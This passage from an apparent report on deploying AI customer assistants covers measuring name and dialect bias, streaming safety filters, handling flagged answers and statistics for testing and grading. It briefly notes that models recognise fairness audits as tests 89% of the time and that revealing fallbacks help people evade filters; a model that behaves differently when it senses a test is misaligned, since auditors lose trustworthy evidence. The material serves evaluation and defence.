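| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The gender results are therefore more trustworthy than the racial ones. A bank that used the smallest model for scoring to save money could easily miss a stereotype that its customers would notice. Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from its memory of earlier chats as when it got the name from instructions the user had written.

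### From dialect stereotypes to a shopping assistant

Customers who never give a name still write in some dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave tweets in African American English or standard American English to 12 versions of older models, including GPT-4, and asked for judgments about the person who wrote them, without mentioning race. One pair of tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

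The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of other speakers. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for other speakers. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were positive, such as "passionate" and "intelligent".

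Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, object that the paid workers who translated the tweets into standard English often made them more formal or removed swear words. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing, which could explain a harsher judgment. Harvey and colleagues suggest ordinary, untranslated tweets as a better comparison. Hofmann and colleagues had already run a second version with untranslated tweets from the same earlier collection, and the results were similar. Those tweets differ in topic, though, so neither version isolates dialect perfectly.

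Harvey and colleagues tested a real customer service, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, with example questions that Amazon had published. They used software based on linguists' descriptions of dialects to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, producing 720 prompts. They entered these by hand in Amazon's app and checked whether each answer was correct.

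Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. Much of the problem came from product questions that left out a form of "to be", such as "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus failed on 25 of 36 of these (69%) because it searched for other products instead of answering. It got 6 of 108 wrong (6%) when the verb was included, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?"

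A filter would have passed those answers, because a list of jackets contains nothing offensive. The test is evidence about a way of writing, but not directly about the people who write that way, because software produced the dialects and real customers may write differently. Rufus was also new when the researchers tested it. But the rise in the failure rate from 6% to 69% is far too large to be due to chance.

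### Conflicting results from current models

Financial advice gives the clearest evidence of a remaining gender difference. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, then sent the requests to GPT-5.2. To separate the model's reaction to gender from the effect of the customer's wording, the study added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random, to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender.

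GPT-5.2 recommended 0.96 percentage points less in diversified share funds for prompts written by women than for prompts written by men when the gender label was the same. When the text was the same, the female label lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points. So about a third of the gap came from the label and the rest from what people wrote. Women mentioned debt and safe savings products more often, and men mentioned stocks more often. Race labels had no detectable effect.

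This seemingly small gap can add up over time. In a separate simulation without added labels, people who followed the advice given to women's prompts throughout their working lives had on average 4.1% (about $60,000) less wealth at 60. Holding fewer shares also means taking less risk, so the advice was not necessarily worse for everyone who received it.

Comparing refusal rates and answer lengths can miss such differences. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that GPT-4o projected higher gains for profiles labelled male, though the answers differed in length by only about one word. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused no one, and their answers averaged 145 to 155 words for every group, but tone and framing varied with the user's stated age, gender or nationality.

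Other recent tests found almost no evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. When the models ranked four job applicants, the effect of being listed first was about as large as any difference between racial groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the files, had found differences in only 4 of 34 results after correction.

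Young and Matthews got a similar result for pain treatment. They tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on written cases in which only the patient's race and sex varied. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Answers varied far more with the choice of model and settings than with the patient's race or sex. Depending on the configuration, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers. The tests put tight limits on differences in pain ratings but were less precise about opioids, where the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

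A bank can learn little about tone from these null results, because the models in both studies returned only ratings, rankings or short structured decisions. A model can give Emily and Lakisha the same score and still write to them quite differently.

The conflict may also come from how a test signals identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier chats and stated identity in 14.8 million requests to three models for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine pairings of model and advice type, at least one signal pointed to an advantage for Black users and another to a disadvantage. A test with a single signal disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but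 a company that tests only names could reach the opposite conclusion from one that tests only dialect.

One reason is that models don't always recognize the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts that stated it, in 9% to 36% of prompts that only gave a name, and in less than 2% of prompts with earlier chats. A test with names may therefore find no bias partly because the model usually doesn't connect the name with a group. Dialect can change an answer even when the model doesn't guess the user's race, as Rufus's trouble with missing verbs suggests.

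Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had used earlier, in which applications were identical except for the names, and the models described these requests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A chat test that shows the model one customer at a time gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

### What equal treatment requires

Even a well-measured difference is unfair only by some standard, and people disagree about which one to use.

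The strictest standard requires identical answers or, since answers vary at random, identical probabilities. For every possible answer y, P(y | request, Emily) should equal P(y | request, Lakisha), apart from the name itself. A looser standard lets the wording differ but requires equal quality, measured by the average score for correctness or helpfulness. Harvey and colleagues use this standard when they argue that a chatbot should serve people equally well if they ask the same thing in different dialects. Others want the assistant to adapt to the customer.

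Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) studied this disagreement in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* by showing people short messages with pairs of suggested replies. The messages varied in names, parental roles, countries, dialect and informal spelling. People who wanted replies to adapt to these differences cited social norms, cultural differences and the courtesy of matching the other person's style. Those who wanted the same reply for everyone thought adapting was unnecessary or too difficult for software, worried about false assumptions, or believed in one correct way to write.

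Giving everyone the same reply can alienate people and push them towards the same language, but adapting replies to each customer can stereotype or offend, for example if an assistant starts imitating a customer's dialect. Some systems that Lucy and colleagues examined offered no suggestions for certain messages, including some that spelled "freezing" as "freeeezing".

Eloundou and colleagues describe a similar conflict over names. A chatbot cannot reliably infer who somebody is from a name, which is a reason to ignore the name. But using the name's likely associations might serve more users on average. Their models sometimes recommended an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which some people would find helpful and others insulting.

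In finance, identical advice can even be wrong. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that investment firms must make recommendations suitable for the client, so a student and a pensioner should not get the same portfolio. It is harder to decide what the assistant may base the difference on. GPT-5.2 might treat "I am a woman" as a sign that the customer dislikes risk, which would be a crude guess about any particular woman. The assistant could instead ask her how much she could afford to lose.

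Adapting to what customers say about their needs is easier to defend than adapting to what their names suggest. On that view, the assistant may give a longer explanation to a customer who says she is new to investing, but it should make the same decision about a late fee after a hospital stay whether the customer is named Emily or Lakisha. Equal quality is then a sensible minimum for most customer service. Who should judge quality is still an open question, since one customer may find an explanation clear and another may find it condescending.

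### Remedies and their side effects

The bank can remove the customer's name before the model sees the request and have ordinary software add "Dear Lakisha" afterwards. This removes any difference caused by the name, but not one caused by what the customer's own words reveal. In Choukhmane and colleagues' test, removing the gender label would have left about two thirds of the gap. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine models could still pick up identity from the prose of CVs without names. The bank could go further and rewrite each message in standard English, but the translated tweets show how easily that changes the tone. Without names, the model may also confuse two holders of a joint account.

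An instruction such as "offer every customer the same options, whatever their name or way of writing" is easy to add to the system prompt, but it isn't guaranteed to work, so the bank has to run the paired test again to see whether it helped. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in two ways without changing the result for Black applicants, but neither wording was meant to reduce bias, and they had found little bias in the first place. A broad instruction could also stop the model from adapting its answers in useful ways, such as giving a beginner a simpler explanation. For the late fee, it would be more dependable to have a fixed rule in ordinary software decide who gets the refund and have the model only write the message. The customer's name can then still affect the tone of the message, but not the refund decision.

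Training can reduce a model's stereotyping. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after the training stage that rewards preferred answers, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards. Hofmann and colleagues, however, found only a partial improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback. GPT-3.5's associations with African Americans were much more favourable when the prompt named them, but its judgments of their dialect had not clearly improved. Raters can penalise an open insult, but they rarely see the pairs of answers that would reveal a hidden difference.

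Safety training may also create new differences. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two openly available models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training that reacts to explicit words for identity. That is plausible, although they did not test the models before and after such training. A model could then refuse to help a customer report discrimination because the customer mentioned being Black, even though that detail is relevant to the complaint.

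Training can also target a specific fault. Harvey and colleagues expect that Rufus would serve many more customers well if it learned to handle questions that omit "is". A company that buys its model from a supplier may have to ask the supplier for this training, or rephrase those questions with its own software.

Periodic audits show whether another remedy worked and whether the difference has returned, but they do not change the answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues include fairness testing among the checks for a bank's generative models, and want the bank to keep monitoring a model once it is in use. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that a company deploys, because results for one model or setting may not hold for another.

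Companies often don't know their customers' race or other traits and face legal and practical obstacles to collecting them, as Lucy and colleagues note, so they use names or dialect as substitutes. If an audit always uses the same names, developers may remove the difference in answers for those names and leave it for everybody else. Changing the names, the requests and the type of signal from one audit to the next makes this less likely, but it makes the results harder to compare over time.

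## When the checks run and what the customer sees

A filter's timing, and what the software shows in place of blocked text, can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. For example, a bank customer asks the assistant what to do about a suspicious phone call, and the model writes, "Tell the caller your PIN and he can empty your account, so hang up." The advice is sound, but if a filter stops the answer after "PIN", the customer reads only "Tell the caller your PIN".

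### Where a check can go

A company can check a conversation at five points.

| Point | What the check can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The message and the earlier chat | The answer, which may turn out fine |
| Retrieved material | Reviews, notes and customer records | Which parts the model will use, and how |
| During writing | The question and the answer so far | The rest of the answer |
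| Finished answer | The question and the whole answer | The customer's reaction and other customers' answers |
| After sending | All of these | A chance to stop the answer |

A check on the customer's message can catch a request for swearing, such as Beauchamp's. But it misses harmless questions that lead to bad answers, and it stops some questions that the model would have handled well. Both kinds of question appear in the training data for the filter in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). About a third of the 18,768 answers to harmful prompts were harmless, while 160 harmful answers followed harmless prompts. The researchers got many of the harmful answers from a model without the usual safety limits, so the proportions in a bank's chats would be very different.

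Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found two approaches to borderline messages in public test sets. "Trust-but-verify" lets the message through and relies on the model to answer properly, while "prevent-at-source" blocks it. Trust-but-verify suits the woman who tells her bank that her husband hits her, provided a later check examines the answer. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs classifiers on both the prompt and the finished answer.

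A check on retrieved material can remove a slur from a product review, or an employee's remark from a delivery record, before either affects the answer. A check on the finished answer can find mockery that builds up over several sentences. Bias usually shows only after the answers are sent, when the company can compare what different customers received.

### How long the customer waits

At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 6 seconds to write a 300-token answer. If the software holds the answer until a filter has checked all of it, the customer waits 6 seconds for the first word. The software can instead show text while the model is still writing, which developers call streaming. If it holds and checks one 20-token sentence at a time, the first sentence appears after 0.4 seconds. If it holds nothing, text appears almost immediately, but the customer may read an insult before the software can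 withdraw it.

Many adults read about four words a second, and a model at this speed writes nearly 40. After the first sentence, the customer is therefore usually still reading when the next one arrives, so holding a sentence back to check it barely delays her. For the same reason, the software can sometimes remove an insult from the screen before she reaches it. But she can notice an obscenity further down before she has read that far, and she may ask why text disappeared.

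The check can be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter meant to finish 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, partly because it generates only one token, meaning "allow" or "block".

The delay from repeated checks adds up if the model pauses for each one. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the delay for a 160-token answer checked in 16 pieces, at 36 milliseconds per check. If the model paused each time, the checks added 576 milliseconds. If it wrote the next piece during each check, they added only 36 milliseconds, for the last piece. The delay stays this short only if each piece takes at least as long to write as to check. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote pieces faster than they could be checked, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

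Cloud services let companies choose between holding text until it is checked and showing it at once. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scans each piece of a response before releasing it, unless the company switches to asynchronous mode. In that mode, the customer gets each piece immediately, and the service blocks later pieces once it finds a violation, but it cannot mask sensitive information. The default interval between checks is 50 characters (roughly 12 tokens), according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*.

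Microsoft also has an asynchronous filter, which is guaranteed to flag a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or 5 seconds of output, so a customer could receive nearly all of a 300-token answer before the violation is flagged. In 2023, Microsoft offered this mode only to approved customers because it could let harmful passages through (Microsoft, 2023).

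Sending text in pieces can also split what a filter is looking for. A phone number might arrive as "07700 900" and then "123", neither of which matches the pattern for a phone number. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a pattern matcher that keeps track of partial matches across pieces, so it can detect a pattern before the software releases the piece that completes it. In more than 100,000 test cases, it made the same decisions as a program that reread the whole text every time. Frost presents it only as a backstop, and it cannot recognise a paraphrase. It also cannot take back pieces already sent, so the customer would still see the first eight of the phone number's eleven digits. Holding text back until each sentence is complete would usually prevent that.

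### Three filters for unfinished answers

Filters trained on complete answers can do badly on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter filter on complete answers and then ran it after every token. It wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless answers. Their Streaming Content Monitor, a filter of the same size, wrongly flagged 2%. Both caught at least 97% of the harmful answers. The two filters differed mainly in their training. A streaming filter has to learn to judge an answer whose ending is missing, and three recent filters were trained to do this with different kinds of labels.

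**The Streaming Content Monitor** (2025) was trained on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with a label for every token. A language model first judged whether each sentence was harmful. In harmful sentences, software then labelled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the rest as harmless. The labels are therefore crude. In "Lazy people never pay their bills", "pay" and "bills" are labelled harmful along with "lazy".

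The monitor stops an answer once it has counted k harmful tokens, consecutive or not. In the tests, raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues recommend a small k for children's content. For customer service, they would accept more misses to avoid annoying customers with false alarms. With k chosen on separate data, the average F1 for harmless and harmful answers was between 95.6 and 97.9, depending on the monitor's size. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. In a 300-token answer, that is 54 tokens, about a second of text, which the customer may already have seen.

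A fixed count also makes the monitor more likely to stop long harmless answers than short ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, independently of each other, and k is 3, it will stop about 8% of harmless 100-token answers and 58% of harmless 300-token ones. A shop would worry most about harmful answers to harmless prompts, but these make up only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in the data.

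**StreamGuard**, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, presented in April 2026, predicts where an answer is heading. To create the training labels, the researchers cut answers off at many points and had four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard scored every completed version for harm, and the label for the unfinished answer was the average:

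label = (1/16) × Σ harm(answer so far + continuation m), summed over m = 1 to 16.

If 12 of the 16 continuations of "People like you should" score 1 and the others 0, the label is 0.75, even though the text so far contains no insult. But the labels miss any harm that the scoring model misses, so if Qwen3Guard doesn't count condescension as harmful, StreamGuard is unlikely to learn to predict it.

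StreamGuard flags an answer after two consecutive unsafe predictions. Its largest version flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard missed 7.9%. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones.

"On time" here means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so without a buffer the customer might have seen most of that sentence. In 91% of the test answers, that sentence was also the opening one, so the result provides little evidence about replies that start politely and turn unpleasant later.

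**SentGuard** (June 2026) checks an answer at the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, each labelled safe, uncertain or unsafe. They cut off unsafe answers most often near the first unsafe sentence so that the model could learn where an answer becomes unsafe. On one test set, adding partial conversations to the training data raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

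While SentGuard checks one sentence, the answering model writes the next, and the customer sees only sentences that have passed. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It decided after 4.7% to 26.7% of the tokens, depending on the test set. Calculated from the tokens saved, this was roughly 16 to 23 tokens in each set, so the percentages vary mainly because the answers differ in length.

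SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers on average, and 15.2% on the worst test set. Even at the average rate, a shop would stop 74 of every 1,000 good replies, which it could not accept. The rate should be much lower for ordinary questions about parcels, because these test sets concentrate on sensitive subjects.

The three sets of results do not show which filter is best, because each paper measured success differently. Only SentGuard comes with a buffer that keeps unchecked text off the screen, but a company could add one to the other two.

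A company that runs its own language model can check answers with less computing. The filter in *SingProbe Technical Report* reads the model's internal state as the model writes, instead of processing the text again, and adds less than 0.5% to the computing time. Companies that rent a model through a cloud service usually cannot access that internal state.

### Stopping too early or too late

StreamGuard's rule of two consecutive unsafe predictions comes from the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Suppose a filter flags one harmless token in 1,000. If a single flag stops the answer and the errors are independent, the chance of stopping a harmless 300-token answer is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Requiring two flags in a row lowers the chance to about 0.03%.

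The real benefit is smaller, because neighbouring predictions are based on almost the same text. If half of all wrong flags repeat at the next token, the rule still stops about 7% of harmless answers. The rule also adds a delay of one token, or 0.02 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

The rule doesn't help if several words in a row look suspicious. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that text with a suspicious beginning can turn out to be harmless, and that harmful intent may become clear only later. In the example about the phone call, every token from "PIN" to "account" might look dangerous until "so hang up" shows that the sentence is a warning. Checking whole sentences avoids this error unless the warning comes in the next sentence.

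A filter that predicts harm will also stop some answers that would have turned out harmless. When Kavumba and colleagues labelled each unfinished answer by its worst continuation instead of the average, StreamGuard flagged 95.1% of unsafe answers on time, up from 92.6%, but false alarms on harmless answers rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Some answers turn bad so gradually that even a good streaming filter reacts late. In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model wrote ten suggestions for ridiculing someone in euphemisms. The risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed the 0.5 threshold at token 105 of 236, when the software had already released four of them. A one-sentence buffer would also have released most of that text, since the score was still below the threshold. Only a check that held the whole answer could have kept all ten suggestions from the user.

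### What to do with a flagged answer

Once a filter has flagged something, the software can respond in five ways.

**A fallback answer** is fast and predictable, but it can reveal what the filter detected. "I can't discuss sexual content" is humiliating for a woman who asked her insurer about a breast examination. It also lets somebody trying to get round the filter learn what to disguise. "I can't help with that here" reveals less, but an ordinary customer can't tell from it whether to rephrase the question or give up. She can get caught in a "doom loop" of trying again and getting the same sentence.

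**Masking** works for an account number, but it can remove information the customer needs. If the filter wrongly flags the bank's own hotline as private data, the customer reads "To report the fraud, call [PHONE_1]." Masking also doesn't fix a rude tone.

**Rewriting** has a second model revise the answer. It suits a reply that is accurate but has the wrong tone, though the second model may also change the facts. For example, "You can't claim this fare after you travel" might become "You may be able to claim this fare after your trip", which is friendlier but false. Air Canada had to pay compensation for a similar statement. The new text is also free-form output, so it needs its own check, and rewriting a 300-token answer takes another 6 seconds at the same speed.

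**A second attempt** has the original model answer again. Because sampling makes answers vary, the new one may be fine, but each attempt is another chance for a bad answer to get past the filter. Suppose a question leads to a bad answer half the time, and the filter catches 80% of bad answers and never flags good ones.

| Response to a flag | Good answer | Bad answer | Fallback answer |
|---|---|---|---|
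| Fallback at once | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| One second attempt, then fallback | 70% | 14% | 16% |

A second attempt gives more customers a good answer, but it also gives more of them a bad one. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the fault comes from an offensive review in the retrieved material or an instruction to tease in the system prompt, the second answer will probably repeat it. The software should therefore change the input before the second attempt, for example by removing the review.

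The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of CARE, a program that holds back 40 tokens, discards text that the filter flags, and prompts the model to reconsider before it continues. It allows up to five retries. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small model's answers that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, which left about one in seven unsafe. The average extra wait was 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

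**Handover to a person** is the best response when a wrong refusal could do serious harm, as with the woman whose husband opens her post. It is also the most expensive. The filter from the earlier example stopped 10,790 of a million answers, nearly all of them good. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take an employee about 900 hours. A handover can fail if nobody is on duty, or if the employee cannot see the chat and the woman has to describe the violence again.

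A company can match its response to the problem. It might mask a stranger's phone number, generate a new answer if the first one contains a condescending sentence, and transfer any conversation about abuse or self-harm to a person.

### How customers react

Evidence on how customers react to blocked answers is indirect. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March. Half said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% said the option to reach a human was essential.

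Customers also seem reluctant to return to a chatbot after a bad experience. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 27% of those surveyed would be willing to try one again. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, only 7% had used one in their most recent contact with customer service. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes this gap to earlier experiences in which chatbots misunderstood a problem, gave generic information or made it harder to reach a person.

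A fallback answer is generic by design, so an unnecessary one could easily count as a bad experience. But the survey covered bad experiences in general, so it does not show whether customers resent a blocked answer as much as a wrong or insulting one. What people say they would do can also differ from what they do. If even some customers leave instead of rephrasing, a false alarm harms the company as well as wasting a few seconds of the customer's time. Keller recommends a visible way to reach an employee, who should receive the information the chatbot has already collected.

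### One answer from start to finish

A customer of an online shop writes, "That's the third parcel you idiots have lost. Where is it?" The shop allows rude messages, so its filter lets this one through. The software fetches the delivery record for her login and removes an employee's remark that she complains a lot. The record shows the driver left the parcel with J. Marsh at number 14. The shop's policy allows the assistant to give the house number but not the neighbour's name.

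The model writes four sentences of 20 tokens each. The table's assumptions are 25 milliseconds for the check on the message, 36 milliseconds for each check on the answer, and no time for retrieval.

| Time | What the software does | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 s | Passes the first sentence | "I'm sorry, you shouldn't have to chase us a third time." |
| 0.86 s | Replaces "J. Marsh" with "a neighbour" in the second | "The driver left your parcel with a neighbour at number 14." |
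| 1.26 s | Stops "This wouldn't happen if you were ever at home" | Nothing new |
| 1.70 s | Passes a second attempt at the third sentence | "We can send your next parcel to a collection point instead." |
| 2.10 s | Passes the fourth sentence and the answer as a whole | "If you'd rather talk to a colleague, just type 'agent'." |

Without any checks, the answer would have taken 1.6 seconds. Most of the extra half second comes from writing the third sentence again. For the second attempt, the software also gives the model the corrected second sentence in place of the original, because otherwise the model could suggest that she ring J. Marsh's doorbell.

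If the second attempt had also failed, the software would have offered to connect her with an employee and sent that employee the order number, the delivery record and the chat. It also stores the discarded sentence so that staff can find out why the model wrote it.

The filter could also have missed the remark about never being at home. The answer would then have been complete sooner, because there would have been no second attempt. The check on the whole answer might have caught the remark at 1.66 seconds, after it had been on the screen for 0.4 seconds. The customer would probably still have been reading the first sentence. The software could then have deleted the remark before she got to it, or left it there and added an apology.

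## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Suppose a bank tests a new assistant in 3,000 conversations and finds nothing unacceptable. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the bank should let customers use the assistant.

### What a clean test shows

If each conversation goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

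(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a bank tests its assistant on n independent conversations and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 rounded. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but an assistant that fails in 0.1% of conversations would pass this test about one time in 20, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, the bank would need three million conversations without a failure.

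One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Careless grading also raises it. If graders notice only 80% of bad conversations, finding none in 3,000 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.125%.

The formula also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones customers will have, which is rarely true. Suppose 2% of the bank's customers write angry messages, but the testers wrote only calm ones. The bound of 0.1% then applies only to calm customers. If half the angry conversations went wrong, the overall failure rate would be at least 1%, ten times the bound.

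Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 conversations, but not 3,000 independent trials of the service. If 1% of customer questions always get a bad answer, a random set of 30 questions has a 74% chance of containing none of them, however often the testers repeat the set.

Customers' questions also change after release, for example when a new scam starts or the bank raises its fees. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, warns that a model can pass every check and still misbehave weeks later, partly because some models keep adapting to new data. Most assistants don't learn from each chat, but new questions, documents and instructions can have the same effect.

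### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Researchers have found ways to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary tests. One is the search for harmful answers by Nazeri and colleagues, which proves that the rate is at least a certain value. Another is importance sampling, in which testers make bad answers more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. If P is the probability of an answer under the normal assistant and Q its probability under the altered one, then

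estimate = (1/n) × Σ P(y) / Q(y), summed over the bad answers among n answers from the altered assistant.

For example, the bank could temporarily add "be rude" to the system prompt and generate 200 answers to the same question. Suppose 100 of them are insulting, and each is 500,000 times less likely under the normal prompt. The estimated rate under the normal prompt is then 100 × 0.000002 / 200, or one insult in a million answers. With ordinary sampling, the bank would need about a million answers to see one insult.

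The estimate covers only the kinds of bad answer that the altered assistant produces. For instance, a rude prompt may never lead it to leak an address. The method also requires token probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide. A few answers with very large ratios can dominate the result.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center used importance sampling to search for inputs that make small language models produce a rare output. This worked better than extrapolating from the models' raw token scores, and both methods worked better than random sampling. But they had an exact mathematical description of the possible inputs, which no bank has for its customers' messages.

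In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each of many test questions was to produce a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could forecast the worst cases for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Such forecasts depend on test questions that resemble the ones users ask.

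### Building the test set

A test set needs several parts because no single kind of test can show both how often an assistant fails and in what ways. The bank's might look like this:

| Part | Example | Conversations | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | A random sample of last year's customer chats | 3,000 | The failure rate in typical use |
| Stressed cases | Typing errors, angry messages, hour-long chats | 1,000 | Conditions in which the assistant gets worse |
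| Red-teaming | Testers try to obtain another customer's address | 500 | Which failures are possible, but not how common they are |
| Repeated sampling | 20 risky questions, 300 times each | 6,000 | Rare bad answers to those questions |

The ordinary requests should include every important kind of customer message. If nobody has sorted the old chats by subject, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest converting them into embeddings, grouping similar ones and sampling from each group. The bank can then test rare groups more heavily and weight the results by each group's share of real chats. Suppose 3% of customers write in anger, and the assistant fails in 6 of 300 tests with angry messages and in no other tests. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.03 × 2%, or 0.06%. A random sample of 300 chats would contain only about nine angry ones.

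To stress-test a model, testers can change a request without changing its meaning; the meaning of the answer should also stay the same. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend using synonyms, adding misspellings and reordering the retrieved documents. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes similar measures, including how much results vary with the prompt and how well they agree with human judgment, although its case study covers sanctions screening.

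The bank should exclude red-teaming results from its failure rate. Red-teamers may also avoid some subjects, as Bloomberg's did with rudeness and bias. Testing for bias also requires matched pairs of requests.

If a model answers a question badly 1% of the time, asking it 300 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

Breeden insists that testers run the system exactly as customers will use it. For example, having the model write out its reasoning only for a test would change its answers. The bank also needs to test with the same system prompt, documents, sampling settings and filters. Testers can then run the system again without the filters to see how much the result depends on them.

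### Grading the answers

The test set above would produce 10,500 conversations. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person 350 hours, so companies often have a language model do most of the grading. They still need people to write the grading rules, judge difficult cases and check the model's grades.

Human graders should work independently from written rules, because otherwise one of them may object to "a damn budget" while another finds it funny. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag 1% of answers at random will agree on 98% of them. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa:

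kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The random graders get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The bank can also use kappa to compare a model's verdicts with people's.

Checking a model grader also means looking for bad answers it missed. Suppose it flags 60 of 10,000 answers. People read all 60 and find that 30 are bad. They also read 500 of the 9,940 answers it passed and find that one is bad. That suggests the grader missed about 20 bad answers, so its recall, the share of bad answers it caught, is around 60%. But one bad answer in 500 is also consistent with as many as 94 missed, which would put recall at 24%. Even if people had found no bad answers in the 500, the grader could still have missed about 60.

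Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to calibrate automatic scores against human judgments and estimate the margin of error. A bank can also mix in deliberately bad answers and count how many the automatic grader catches. This requires less human reading, but it measures recall only for the kinds of failure the bank thought to include.

Model graders can share the biases of the model they grade. Breeden cites research on this problem but blames vague questions such as "Is this message ethically biased?", which leave the meaning of "biased" to the grader. He recommends that people list specific statements that must be true of every acceptable message. For the bank, one might be "The reply does not comment on the customer's spending habits." Such statements make a verdict easier to check, but both models may still miss a politely worded comment on spending.

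### Validation at two banks

Validation is a check of a model by people who did not build it. In the process that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe, a bank first rates the risk of each use of a model, based on how much the business relies on the output and how much damage an error could do. Developers then test the model, and a validation team reviews their work and runs its own tests.

For a customer assistant, the validation team would check the choice of model, the data, the prompts and the sampling settings. It would also compare the assistant with a simpler alternative and look for groups of similar requests that the assistant handles unusually badly. The overall failure rate can hide such a group. If 1% of questions are about bereavement and the assistant answers 10% of these coldly, those answers add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

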